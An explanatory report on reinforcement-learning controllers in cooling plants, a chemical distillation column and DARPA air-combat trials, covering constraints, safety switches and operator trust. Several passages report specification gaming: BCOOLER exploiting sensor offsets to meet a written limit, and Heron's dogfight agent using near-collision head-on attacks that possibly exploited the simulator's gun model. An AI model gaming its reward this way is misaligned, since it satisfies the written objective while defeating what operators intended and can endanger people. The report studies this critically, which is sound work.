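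Some of the savings had a clear physical explanation. BCOOLER often asked for colder water from the tower than the old rules did, which increased the tower's power use but reduced the chillers' by more. It also learned to correct for sensor drift. In one case, a chiller's sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor in the main supply pipe, and BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47 °F so that the pipe sensor would read 45 °F, the upper limit. This saves energy without harm if the pipe sensor is accurate. If that sensor had drifted instead, BCOOLER would meet the written limit with water that was too warm.

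Both controllers sometimes violated the limits on sensor readings, at similar rates, and some limits were too tight for either to meet. The old rules had been running the plants before anyone wrote the limits down, so their violations suggest that the written limits were stricter than what the managers had accepted in practice.

### Writing down what facility managers know

A facility manager can easily say whether something is wrong in a particular situation. Luo and colleagues found it much harder to get a complete list of possible problems in advance and in mathematical form. The managers had never had to think about their facilities' limits this way. After many discussions with them and with Trane, the list contained 59 constraints on actions and 24 on observations.

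A constraint on an action might set a maximum for a chiller's temperature setpoint, which BCOOLER can guarantee by never sending a higher value. A constraint on an observation might require the water temperature measured in a pipe to stay below 45 °F. That temperature also depends on the weather and on how much heat the building produces, so BCOOLER can only predict whether its actions will meet the constraint, and the prediction can be wrong.

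Some constraints were complicated. In one example from Luo and colleagues, the limit on a measured temperature depends on six other quantities, a mixture of measurements and values chosen by the facility manager, which can change over time. In simplified notation, the constraint is

$$T \le \min\left(C,\ L(x) + 3\right)$$

where $T$ is the measured temperature, $C$ is a ceiling, and $L(x)$ is a basic limit that changes with another measurement, $x$. Suppose, as an illustration, that $x$ is the outdoor temperature and $T$ is the temperature of the chilled water. The manager allows water at 50 °F when it is 60 °F outside, and 44 °F when it is 80 °F outside. $L$ follows a straight line between these two points, so at 70 °F outside it is 47 °F, and it stays level beyond them. Adding the tolerance of 3 degrees gives a limit of 50 °F, unless the ceiling is lower. A manager might express all this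 by saying that the water can be a bit warmer when it's cool outside.

The designers also had trouble finding out how much each limit mattered. Facility managers would accept small violations of the limits on observations, which a penalty in the reward could express. But someone would then have to decide how much energy it is worth using to avoid one degree of excess heat, and Luo and colleagues found it very hard to get such numbers from people. They couldn't make the limits absolute either, because no controller can guarantee a future sensor reading. Instead, they ruled out actions predicted to violate a limit and adjusted the limits by hand when this caused problems. They also measured energy over a fixed period instead of using a discount factor, partly because facility managers found a fixed period easier to understand.

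Even simple mistakes could change what a limit meant. In some cases, for example, a sensor reported readings in different units from the constraint.

The constraints could also conflict. Suppose that each running pump must deliver at least 900 gallons a minute, that at least two pumps must run, and that the total flow must not exceed 1,700 gallons a minute. Each limit sounds reasonable, but two pumps at the minimum already deliver 1,800 gallons a minute, so no setting satisfies all three. With 59 constraints on actions, some containing values that managers had picked for their own site, such conflicts were hard to see in advance. The designers discovered them when BCOOLER filtered its candidates and had none left. They then identified the conflicting constraints and worked with Trane to decide which were necessary.

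Luo and colleagues found other limits that were too tight by comparing BCOOLER's decisions with those of the old rules. Several times the rules had taken an action that BCOOLER would also have chosen if its constraints had allowed it. The team worked with Trane to relax those constraints. They describe this work as time-consuming but necessary, and say it depended on close collaboration with cooling experts.

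Both methods are better at finding constraints that are too strict than constraints that are missing. When a constraint is too strict, an empty list of candidates is impossible to overlook, and a comparison shows any saving that was blocked. If the managers forgot to mention a limit, BCOOLER would just have more settings to choose from, and someone would have to notice the problem in the plant. That is a good reason to keep people watching a new controller even when it stays within every written limit.

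The plant had safeguards against some of these mistakes. The sequence of operations ran the plant by default, and BCOOLER took over only when an operator switched it on. If no permitted action was left, or if BCOOLER broke a constraint by more than the tolerated amount, control automatically returned to the sequence of operations. Either DeepMind or Trane could also switch BCOOLER off if they were uncomfortable with its recommendations, and Trane then had to switch it back on by hand. The building management system, the software that runs the equipment, had its own safety checks and could change an action before passing it on.

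The people at these sites therefore specified more than before, and the designers had to keep revising the constraints while the plant was running.

### Pilots and doubts since 2024

In September 2024, Meta described a pilot that had been running since 2021 in one of its data-centre regions. Most of the company's data centres cool their servers with outside air, adding a mist of water when the air is too hot or too dry. The RL policy chose one setpoint, the amount of air supplied to the servers. The building management system had previously calculated that setpoint from a few measurements, such as the computers' power use and the temperature in front of the servers, so RL again took over a job that software was already doing.

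Meta trained the policy in a physics simulator because it considered learning on a live data centre too risky. The program started from conditions in the historical records, tried different airflows in the simulator, and used the airflows that earned the best rewards as examples for the policy. The simulator could also produce conditions that had never occurred, which helps at a new site with no records. Over the pilot, the fans used 20% less energy and the site used 4% less water on average. Meta says temperatures stayed within their limits and that it was extending the method to its other existing data centres.

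A simulator doesn't guarantee success, however. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, published in May 2026, examines a heating network at the ETA Research Factory. The network has a boiler, a heat store and two gas-fired units that produce heat and electricity. A policy trained in simulation decided when to run the units and when to fill or empty the store. The paper compares this policy with the usual rules over 90 simulated days and then over three days on the real plant.

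| Measure | Rules, simulated | RL, simulated | Rules, real | RL, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall in supply temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| Average run of the gas-fired units (hours, longer is better) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ emissions (g per kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

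In simulation, the policy did better on everything except wear, which was worse because the policy started and stopped the gas-fired units more often. On the real plant, it kept only a small advantage in emissions. Its supply temperature fell further short of the target, which matters most to a factory that needs the heat. The designers had calibrated the simulator with real measurements, and over two days its electricity and gas totals were within 6% and 5% of the real ones, but that wasn't accurate enough for the gains to carry over. The test lasted only three days, and the plant was in a different state at the start of each run, but the drop in supply temperature is large enough to take seriously.

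Unexpectedly, the policy also switched the heat store constantly between filling and emptying, and never ran the second gas-fired unit. This kept the temperatures steady but made no use of changing electricity prices, one of the main reasons for having the store. The paper attributes this behaviour to the reward weights, a discount factor that made later savings count for too little, and the lack of forecasts among the policy's inputs. It adds that operators may be reluctant to accept a controller whose behaviour differs so much from the rules they know.

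These results differ so much that it is hard to say what a typical plant would save. Uptime Institute, a data-centre research organisation, warns that published savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what operators can achieve at their own sites. Its *AI cooling optimization* (2026) notes that people still cite Google's 40% from 2016. Uptime Institute (2025) reports savings of 11% to 15% for an RL system that controls chillers and cooling towers at Singapore's National Supercomputing Centre, but these are cost savings. Meta's 20% covers only the supply fans. If fans used a quarter of a site's cooling energy, a 20% saving on fans would reduce that energy by 5%. The savings reported by Luo and colleagues are the easiest to interpret, because their paper explains what they measured and what they compared it with.

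Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026) found an even wider range of reported savings in their review of RL studies on heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC), *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*. The figures run from 5–12% of heating energy to 20–70% of energy costs. They come from both simulations and field tests, and the baselines differ. The reviewers also note that few studies show full-scale use in real buildings with commercial equipment.

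Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues mainly examine where RL fits into a building's existing controls. It can tune a PID loop, replace the loop, work with MPC, or choose setpoints for loops that stay as they are. The systems at Google, Meta and the two Trane sites mostly chose setpoints, which is the easiest option to add to an old building because it requires little more than permission to write new targets. Even where RL commands the equipment directly, they conclude that "replacement is rarely total", since a conventional layer underneath usually still enforces the limits. That conclusion is based largely on one energy-storage system, but it also applies to the cooling plants here.

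That lower layer can cause problems in training. In the storage system, the low-level controller altered any command that broke a limit, and the policy received too little feedback to learn which commands were acceptable. The designers added penalties for such commands to the reward. The DIII-D policy that ran into a minimum beam power had a related problem because its designers had left that limit out of training.

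The conventional layers allow operators to switch off the learned controller. A cooling plant can return to its old rules within minutes and lose only some efficiency, provided someone has kept those rules up to date and the operators can still run the plant with them.

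## A distillation column that operators used to run by hand

At a synthetic-rubber plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, RL took over work from people, not from software as in the fusion experiments and most of the cooling plants. Operators there adjusted two valves on a distillation column about every 15 minutes. In 2022, the plant gave this job to a policy trained with an algorithm called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP). Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, had developed the algorithm with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. The plant belonged to the chemical company JSR when the project began and now belongs to ENEOS Materials.

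### Steady level, pure product and little steam

The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Distillation separates a mixture by heating it, so that substances with lower boiling points evaporate more easily and rise as vapour while the rest runs down the column as liquid. Butadiene is hard to separate this way because the other hydrocarbons in the mixture boil at similar temperatures. The liquid in the column has to stay at a steady level, since fluctuations can spoil the product. The column should also run on as much waste heat as possible, because the alternative is steam, which takes money and energy to produce.

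These aims can conflict, especially when the weather changes. If rain cools the column, less liquid boils off and the level may start to rise. Extra steam would correct this, but adding it too readily would waste energy, so an operator has to judge how far the level will move before deciding how much heat to add.

In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a set of interviews with plant staff, one employee recalls that staff had tried and failed to automate the valves with the plant's ordinary control system and advanced process control (APC), which, like MPC, relies on a model of the process. Yokogawa (2022) adds that even at automated plants, experienced operators often have to suspend automatic control when rain suddenly changes the temperature.

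The team chose the column for this reason. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said at Yokogawa's 2026 user conference that they didn't want to replace PID or APC where it already worked well. That was sensible, but it doesn't show that only RL could have controlled the column. Controlling two valves is a small problem for MPC, and Yokogawa's releases don't describe the APC designs that failed or how much work went into them.

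### How FKDPP learns from few trials

The clearest published account of the method on real equipment concerns three water tanks. Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control*, used KDPP, the algorithm from which FKDPP takes most of its name. Water flowed from the top tank through the middle one to the bottom one. The policy controlled the valve feeding the top tank and had to keep the bottom tank 30% full. This is difficult by hand because the bottom tank responds late to any change in the valve. The reward at each step was

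$$R = 0.1\,\bigl(30 - |L - 30|\bigr)$$

where $L$ is the level of the bottom tank in per cent. A level of 30% earned 3, and a level of 20% or 40% earned 2.

Every two seconds, the policy left the valve alone or moved it by 1% or 3% in either direction. Each trial started with the bottom tank empty and lasted 200 steps, or a little under seven minutes. The program updated the policy after each trial and stopped after 30 trials, about four hours in all.

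Two features help the algorithm learn from so little experience. First, it limits how much the policy changes in each update, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. If opening the valve by 3% looks best after one trial, a simpler algorithm might switch to that move at once, although the trial may have been misleading. KDPP might only raise the probability of choosing it from 20% to 30% until there is more evidence. Second, it uses a "kernel", a formula for how similar two situations are, to estimate the value of a move from what happened in similar situations, so it doesn't have to try every move at every water level.

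Takami and colleagues repeated the 30 trials ten times with each of two versions of the policy's inputs, and compared the results with those of a PID controller. They counted a controller as settled once the level stayed within 5% of the target.

| Controller | Time to settle | Average level afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 208 s | 29.96% |
| KDPP, one set of readings per step | Never settled | 26.56 ± 11.95% |
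| KDPP, four sets of readings per step | 82 s | 31.36 ± 1.49% |

The first version failed, probably because a single set of readings shows the water level but not whether it is rising or falling. The second version opened the valve fully and began closing it before the water reached the target, so the level hardly overshot. It settled much faster than PID, but then held the water slightly too high. Training may not have corrected this because an error of 1.36 percentage points lowers the reward by less than 5% of its maximum. The PID controller overshot, but Takami and colleagues had tuned it with a rule from 1942 that often causes overshoot, so a better-tuned one might have come closer to the policy's performance.

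FKDPP adds the "factorial" part, meant for plants with many valves. With five possible moves for each valve, two valves have 25 combinations and ten valves have almost 10 million. The algorithm splits this choice into smaller ones so that it doesn't have to evaluate every combination. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) tested a related version on a simulated chemical plant, where it learned a stable policy that performed comparably to a leading model-based controller. For the same simulated plant, *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control* (Zhu, Takami and colleagues, 2022) then developed a version that keeps improving even when designers choose its training settings badly. The Yokkaichi column has only two valves to adjust, so the factorial part probably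 mattered less there.

At Yokkaichi the policy learned in a simulator, so needing few trials mainly sped up development. Takamitsu Matsubara, the Nara professor who helped develop FKDPP, makes the same point in Yokogawa's 2022 release. In its announcement of the column's formal adoption, Yokogawa (2023) quotes him as saying that reward function design is the key to reinforcement learning, but gives no formula for the column's reward. Someone had to decide how large a deviation in level to accept in order to save a given amount of steam, a judgement that operators had previously made several times an hour.

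### From simulator to operator to valve

The project began in August 2020, about 17 months before the policy ran the column unaided. Yokogawa built a simulator from the column's design information and trained the policy in it. The two companies then checked the policy against past operating data, especially what it would have done when problems occurred. This check can expose a dangerous command, but the team still relied on the simulator to predict the effects of commands that operators had never given.

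Engineers then used live data to check whether the policy's commands were stable, whether the product would meet its specification, and whether veteran operators were satisfied with the instructions. If the policy's behaviour was hard to explain or the energy saving was unclear, they went back to training.

For six months, operators reviewed the policy's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the plant's control system. Google's operators had found this too much effort, but it added less work at Yokkaichi because operators there were already setting the valves by hand. Sakura said the long review reduced the risk and helped operators understand and trust the model.

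The team connected the policy directly to the control system only after that. Sakura said the AI model "was never the only safety barrier." Rule-based limits restricted the policy's commands. The existing alarms stayed active, as did the interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions are met. The control system also worked with the plant's emergency shutdown equipment. The companies planned in advance what to do if the policy malfunctioned, and operators could switch it off at any time.

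### The 35-day trial and what followed

The policy controlled the column for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. At their old pace, operators would have made about 3,400 rounds of adjustments in that time. Sakura reports that nobody took over manually and that all the product met its specification. Yokogawa called the trial a world first, based on its own survey.

The plant then shut down for scheduled maintenance, and the policy went back into use in April. In March 2023, after about a year of operation, the companies announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted it. During that year, outdoor temperatures had varied by about 40 °C and the composition of the feed had changed daily. By the time of Sakura's talk in 2026, the system had been in use for more than four years, and he reported no problems related to the model. This long use is the strongest evidence for the system,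 since a plant would be unlikely to keep a controller for years if it regularly spoiled the product.

The claim that the policy is robust to changes in the plant is weaker. According to the 2023 release, the same control model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. But in the staff interviews, Yokogawa describes the model that started in April 2022 as a new version, refined with data from ENEOS Materials. If both accounts refer to the same shutdown, the policy that controlled the modified plant was a refined version of the earlier one.

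The best-known figure is a 40% cut in steam use and carbon dioxide emissions compared with manual control. According to a footnote in the 2023 release, the comparison covers only the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. Control Global and the staff interviews give the figure without this qualification. If a hypothetical column used 10 tonnes of steam an hour, including 2 tonnes to maintain the level, a 40% cut would save 0.8 tonnes, or 8% of the total.

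Yokogawa started selling the technology before the formal adoption, announcing a commercial FKDPP service in February 2023 for edge controllers, industrial computers installed close to the equipment they control (Yokogawa, 2023). PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025) describes a standard procedure for producing an FKDPP model, starting with two years of a plant's operating records. The production team at Yokkaichi wants to try the method next on polymerisation, the later stage in which butadiene becomes rubber, but expects it to be difficult.

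### What an independent test would have to show

All the published results from the column come from Yokogawa and its customer, ENEOS Materials, or from coverage that Yokogawa sponsored, including Control Global's article. The two companies also evaluated the system themselves. They had good reason to be careful, because an unstable column would have cost ENEOS Materials money, but they also had reasons to present the project as a success. They published too little for an outsider to check the savings.

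Japan's government has set out a way to assess such systems. The Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes' *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021) includes the Yokogawa and JSR project. In its examples, developers set separate, measurable goals for avoiding risk and for performing well. For a system that predicts the thickness of pipe walls, for instance, avoiding risk means limiting the errors that make a wall seem thicker than it is. The summary appeared ten months before the 35-day trial, however, so it can't confirm the results. The project's leaders at Yokogawa and JSR had also served together on a committee that drew up government guidelines for assessing AI in plants, so they probably knew the requirements well, but that isn't the same as an assessment by outsiders.

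An independent test could alternate between the policy and experienced operators, as Luo and colleagues alternated their two controllers in cooling plants. A third period under a well-tuned MPC controller would help show whether the column needed RL at all. The testers would have to run the test over several seasons and report the total steam used per tonne of butadiene, how far the level strayed, and how often the product missed its specification. This last figure is also missing for the years of manual control, so it is hard to say how much the policy improved quality. Testers could also feed the policy a drifting level reading in the simulator to see whether the limits and alarms would catch the error before it disrupted the column.

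### Watching valves that the operators used to set

According to Yokogawa's account of the 35-day trial in 2022, the column needed only monitoring and "basically, no human intervention". But one member of the production team recalls getting several phone calls from operators asking if they could stop the AI. They were nervous because the policy moved the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. The plant's safety plan let them switch it off, yet some evidently felt that they should ask first. The absence of manual takeovers therefore probably reflects the answers they got as well as the quality of the control.

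The team says the operators are now comfortable with the system and can learn from its unexpected moves. The staff attribute these moves partly to the policy's ability to operate both valves at once, which a person can't do. The current policy keeps the level within 5% of its target. The team hopes to narrow this to about 2%, which it says would further reduce the operators' workload. The column apparently still takes some of their attention.

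Nobody seems to have measured how much work the policy saved. Yokogawa says it reduced workload, human error and mental stress, but gives no figures. Operators probably have less to do now that they no longer adjust two valves every 15 minutes. Given the phone calls, it is less clear that they feel less stress. The companies could have found out by asking operators to rate their stress before and after the change.

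The published accounts also report no test of whether operators can still run the column by hand. Asked about the risk of AI control, one of the staff said that they could simply stop it and "go back to normal DCS operation", referring to the plant's distributed control system. A cooling plant can go back to its old automatic rules, but here an operator would have to adjust the two valves by hand, probably in the kind of unusual conditions that made someone switch the policy off.

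After four years, some operators may never have run the column by hand regularly. ENEOS Materials automated it partly because experienced staff were retiring, so some of the skill might have disappeared anyway. The plant could check how much skill remains by having each shift run the column manually for a few hours at a time in calm weather, and comparing the level and steam use with the policy's.

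## Air combat, where the pilot sets the task and the software flies

At the Yokkaichi plant, operators stopped setting the valves because the companies wanted a steadier column and lower steam use, but in air combat the aim is to change the pilot's role. DARPA, the US military's research agency, set up its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme to build pilots' trust in software that flies the aircraft, so that crewed and uncrewed aircraft can fight as a team. ACE began with dogfights, which are close-range fights between aircraft, because pilots have to master them before they learn more complicated missions.

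### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA first held a contest in simulation. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built a simulator in which programs flew F-16 fighters one-on-one. Eight teams entered and had 11 months from the kick-off to the final in August 2020.

Both the entries and the practice opponents that APL supplied ranged from hand-written rules to pure machine learning. A basic opponent used nested PID loops to steer towards its target. A scripted one matched the situation to a prepared response, such as slowing sharply to make an enemy closing in from behind overshoot. The most advanced learned through self-play, a form of RL in which a program fights earlier versions of itself.

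The only weapon was the gun, and a program "fired" it just by pointing the aircraft's nose. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, give the damage per second as

$$D(d) = \frac{3000 - d}{2500} \quad \text{for } 500 \le d \le 3000$$

where $d$ is the distance to the opponent in feet. Outside this range the damage was zero, and the opponent also had to be inside a cone 2 degrees wide in front of the nose. A hit at 500 feet (150 m) did damage five times as fast as one at 2,500 feet (760 m). An aircraft lost when its health reached zero or when it dropped below 1,000 feet, and a fight with no loser after 300 seconds was a draw.

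Heron Systems, a company with about 30 employees, won the tournament, beating Lockheed Martin 16–4 in the final. Its agent then beat an F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the US Air Force's weapons instructor course, in all five fights. According to the Center for Public Integrity, Banger never fired a shot.

In every cycle, the simulator gave the agents information that no pilot gets in a real fight: the opponent's exact position, speed, orientation and remaining health. The organisers tried to compensate by giving Banger a virtual-reality headset that displayed the opponent's distance and relative position, but he still had to find these on the display and react. DeMay and colleagues acknowledge that perfect information made the contest unrealistic. The result is good evidence that an agent can learn to manoeuvre and aim through RL, but little evidence of how the agent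 would cope with a radar that loses its target.

### Heron's single network and Lockheed's hierarchy

Heron engineer Benjamin Bell said the team had used only reinforcement learning (Aviation Today, 2020). Its network issued about ten commands a second, while most competitors seemed to issue about 50. Bell thought the slower rate made the flying smoother and forced the agent to line up shots it could hold.

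Lockheed's agent, the runner-up, had a hierarchical design. Three policies could each fly the whole fight, and a fourth, the selector, chose between them ten times a second. The designers gave the three different rewards:

| Policy | What its reward favoured |
|---|---|
| Control zone | Getting behind the opponent and staying there without overshooting |
| Aggressive shooter | Aiming at the opponent from any direction, with up to twice the reward at close range |
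| Conservative shooter | Aiming from any direction, with the same reward at any distance within range |

All three also lost reward for being in the opponent's sights and for flying too low. The selector's reward was closer to the contest's scoring. The selector gained up to about 5 for having the opponent in its sights and lost up to about 5 for being in the opponent's. Smaller penalties, up to 1 for pointing away from the opponent and up to 4 for flying too low, guided it when neither aircraft had a shot. A former pilot and an Air Force officer watched recordings of the policies, and the team revised the rewards until the flying looked right.

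This agent also won all five of its fights against a graduate of the weapons instructor course, but it lost to Heron's, probably in part because of a change the designers had made to speed up training. Fights in training usually ended soon after the first hit, which gave the shooting policies little practice, so the team gave both aircraft ten times their normal health. In the final, Lockheed's agent scored 7% more hits than Heron's, but from further away, so each did less damage. Inside 800 feet it tended to stop attacking and prepare for the next pass, and it often lost the fight as a result. This tactic makes sense for an aircraft with ten times the health, and Pope and colleagues suspect that the extra health caused it. They add that the agent couldn't observe its opponent's health, so it sometimes let a nearly beaten opponent escape.

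### Attacks that pilots' training rules forbid

Heron's agent usually turned straight towards its opponent, fired head-on and swerved at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet (30 m) of a collision. Two aircraft approaching each other at a combined 1,200 miles an hour (1,900 km/h) cross the whole scoring range in about 1.4 seconds. Expert drone pilots need about 0.2 seconds to react to what they see, so a person could make only a few corrections in those 1.4 seconds.

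The Center for Public Integrity reports that US pilots in training normally may not come within 500 feet of each other or face off directly. The rule prevents collisions and also makes sense in combat, where a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris. The damage formula accounted for neither risk. It gave no points inside 500 feet, but it also deducted none, even when an attack ended in a near miss.

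Whether this was reward hacking depends on what the organisers wanted. They named the accurate forward attacks as the key to Heron's success, which suggests they accepted the tactic, at least within the contest. Georgia Tech's GTRI team, which also competed, saw it as a sign of the agent's capability, since such shots are hard to make. But The Next Web (2020) quotes Dan Javorsek, who ran ACE for DARPA, as saying that the AI might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" of the simulator. The gun model is one possible source, because it scored a hit whenever the nose pointed the right way, without simulating bullets.

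Banning head-on attacks might have changed which agent won. Pope and colleagues report that whenever Lockheed's agent survived the first pass, it could generally gain and keep the better position. They have an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because they trained the agent with a reward for getting behind its opponent.

However, the training rule may not suit an uncrewed aircraft. Peter Singer, of the think tank New America, suggests using such aircraft to draw fire away from human pilots, and a commander might then accept a near collision to destroy a dangerous enemy. Someone has to decide how much the aircraft is worth relative to its target, and if that value is built into the reward, the designer makes the decision instead of the commander.

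### The X-62A against a crewed F-16

ACE next moved to the X-62A, an F-16 the Air Force had modified so that software could fly it. Engineers were updating its software at Edwards Air Force Base in August 2022. MeriTalk reports that the teams went from installing the first learned agents to a dogfight in less than a year. Like the racing-drone teams, they had to revise the software repeatedly between flights, but their flights had people on board and another crewed aircraft nearby.

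The test team was cautious mainly in how it ordered the tests. Maryann Karlen, deputy commandant of the Air Force's Test Pilot School, says in The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* that the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16 in September 2023. It started with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones, and finally flew nose-to-nose. The aircraft came as close as 2,000 feet (600 m) at 1,200 miles an hour. That distance is four times the minimum in the training rule and 20 times that of Heron's closest passes. Flying Magazine's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* describes the software's conduct as safe and ethical, but that broad claim is harder to check than the distance between the aircraft.

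Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI independently. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* states that they never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. But the switch offered only limited protection. If the aircraft were closing at 1,200 miles an hour, they were little more than a second from colliding at 2,000 feet. A safety pilot who waited for an obvious mistake at that point would probably have been too late, so much of the protection had to come from the rules on distance and the gradual build-up.

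DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) announced the flights but gave no result. The European's *US Air Force Reveals First AI vs Human Dogfight* reports that the Air Force wouldn't say who won. The public evidence shows that the software could fly close to a crewed fighter without the safety pilots stepping in, but not that it fought as well as that fighter's pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that dogfighting was just the problem they had to solve to start testing autonomous AI in the air.

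### Measuring whether pilots trust it

Trust was ACE's stated goal from the beginning. After the 2020 contest, DARPA (2020) said the programme was moving on to "measuring pilot trust on actual aircraft". Its later announcements of the X-62A and F-16 flights describe trust as an aim but report no measurements. In May 2024, the Secretary of the Air Force flew in the AI-piloted F-16, after a series of tests that Johns Hopkins APL says started in April. His decision to fly shows confidence in the test team and the safety pilot's switch as well as in the software.

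More trust is useful only if the software is reliable enough to justify it. Javorsek hoped the AlphaDogfight champion would earn the respect of an F-16 pilot, but a pilot who trusted the agent because of its five wins would be relying on results from a simulation with perfect information. A good measurement would therefore have to compare pilots' trust with the software's reliability, for instance by checking whether pilots intervene more often in situations where the software makes mistakes.

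### From the Gripen E to uncrewed teams

In 2025, the Swedish aircraft maker Saab and the German defence company Helsing flew a learned agent called Centaur in a Gripen E fighter over the Baltic Sea. Helsing (2025) links Centaur to self-play reinforcement learning. The flights tested combat beyond visual range, where pilots find the enemy with sensors and use missiles. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft and signalled to the pilot when to fire. *Saab achieves a first, flying a Gripen E with Helsing’s Centaur AI* (Felstead, 2025) reports that the opponent was a crewed Gripen D.

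The accounts differ on how much Centaur did. Saab (2025) announced three successful flights, the first on 28 May, and both Saab and Helsing describe the Gripen E as giving control to Centaur. But according to Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’*, a pilot followed the agent's commands, and only the third flight involved a real opponent. The companies' description is more direct evidence of who held control, but they were also promoting the product. In both accounts, the pilot decided whether to fire.

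Saab says the team varied the starting distance, speed and angle, and sometimes switched off the command-and-control data that the aircraft normally receives. This was a more demanding test than AlphaDogfight, where the agents had perfect information. But three flights are too few to estimate how often the agent would make a bad recommendation.

DARPA (2026) announced in July flights of standard F-16s that the Air Force had converted into test aircraft under the VENOM programme. A pilot on board monitors the AI agent and can switch between human and AI control. A follow-on programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), will use these aircraft to test several agents together beyond visual range. DARPA expects this to prepare pilots to command teams of uncrewed aircraft, including the planned Collaborative Combat Aircraft.

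Not all of this can be counted as reinforcement learning. Hand-written software can also keep an aircraft on a route or in formation, and software can be called an "AI agent" however it was produced.

| Aircraft | Method named in the announcements | The pilot's part |
|---|---|---|
| X-62A, 2023 | Machine learning | Safety pilots on board could disengage it |
| Gripen E, 2025 | Self-play RL | On board, decided whether to fire |
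| VENOM F-16, 2026 | "AI", with no training method named | On board, monitors and switches control |
| Collaborative Combat Aircraft | None | Will command from elsewhere |

The "reinforcements" in AIR's name refer to military support, not to a training method.

### The case for a commander who doesn't fly

In the intended division of work, a person chooses the mission, the targets and the acceptable risks, and software flies the aircraft. The software can react faster and aim more steadily than a person, as Heron's agent did. A pilot who no longer has to fly could attend to the wider fight, and the loss of an uncrewed aircraft kills no one on its own side. James Valpiani, then the manager of AIR, said that AI could help people manage the complexity of combat beyond visual range, but that hard questions about its performance and trustworthiness remained.

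The Gripen flights show one way to divide the work, in which software can manoeuvre for minutes while the pilot decides only whether to fire. This is easier at long range than in a dogfight, where the chance to shoot may pass before the pilot can answer a prompt.

Checking targets becomes harder when one pilot supervises several aircraft. If a pilot needs 15 seconds to check a proposed target, and four uncrewed aircraft propose one each at the same time, the last request waits 45 seconds before the pilot looks at it. By then the target may have moved out of range or fired first. The pilot can check less carefully, refuse some requests, or approve a group of targets in advance and leave the timing to the software.

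A pilot in another aircraft may know about the target only through the sensors and software that proposed it. If the sensors and software have mistaken a friendly aircraft for an enemy, the pilot may not notice the error even with more time to study the same display.

### What US policy requires of human judgement

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it doesn't require a person to approve every shot.

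The directive regulates who selects the target, not who flies the aircraft. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It is semi-autonomous if it engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A semi-autonomous weapon may still find and prioritise targets and time its own shots. A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a specific group, but every aircraft of a certain model does not. So an uncrewed fighter that flew itself and chose when to shoot could still be semi-autonomous if a pilot had selected the enemy formation beforehand.

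Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The main exceptions include weapons that defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target equipment, not people. In urgent cases, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review.

Several requirements matter especially for learned software. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour and use adaptive opponents, who might expose a tactic that works only in a simulator. The controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or get further instructions. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms can require a new review. This could slow a designer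 who wants to retrain a policy every few weeks, but without it, the software in service might fly quite differently from the version officials approved.

Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive repeats the phrase about human judgement from the 2012 version without clearing up its ambiguity. CNAS (2023), a US think tank, explains that the phrase has been central to the US position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, so changing it would have been significant. Some flexibility is reasonable, since a crew defending a ship against a salvo of missiles has less time than a pilot planning an attack. But the phrase offers little guidance for the pilot who has four requests waiting. The directive requires training and a clear display, but it sets no minimum time for a decision and no maximum number of aircraft per commander.

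## What the written objective leaves out

The goal of every system described so far fits in a sentence, such as winning a dogfight or cooling a building with less energy. Before training can start, people have to turn that sentence into a specification. Whatever they leave out has no effect on training, however obvious it seems to an operator.

### What a one-sentence goal turns into

The table compares six of the systems. The last column gives only the main additions.

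| System | Goal | What people had to add |
|---|---|---|
| TCV tokamak | Give the plasma a chosen shape and current | Good and bad values for each error, a rule for combining them, conditions for ending a simulated shot |
| Tearing control on DIII-D | High pressure without tearing | A threshold for acceptable risk |
| Swift racing drone | Fly the lap fast | Terms for camera direction, smooth commands and collisions |
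| Trane cooling plants | Use less energy | 83 constraints, plus rules for the number of chillers |
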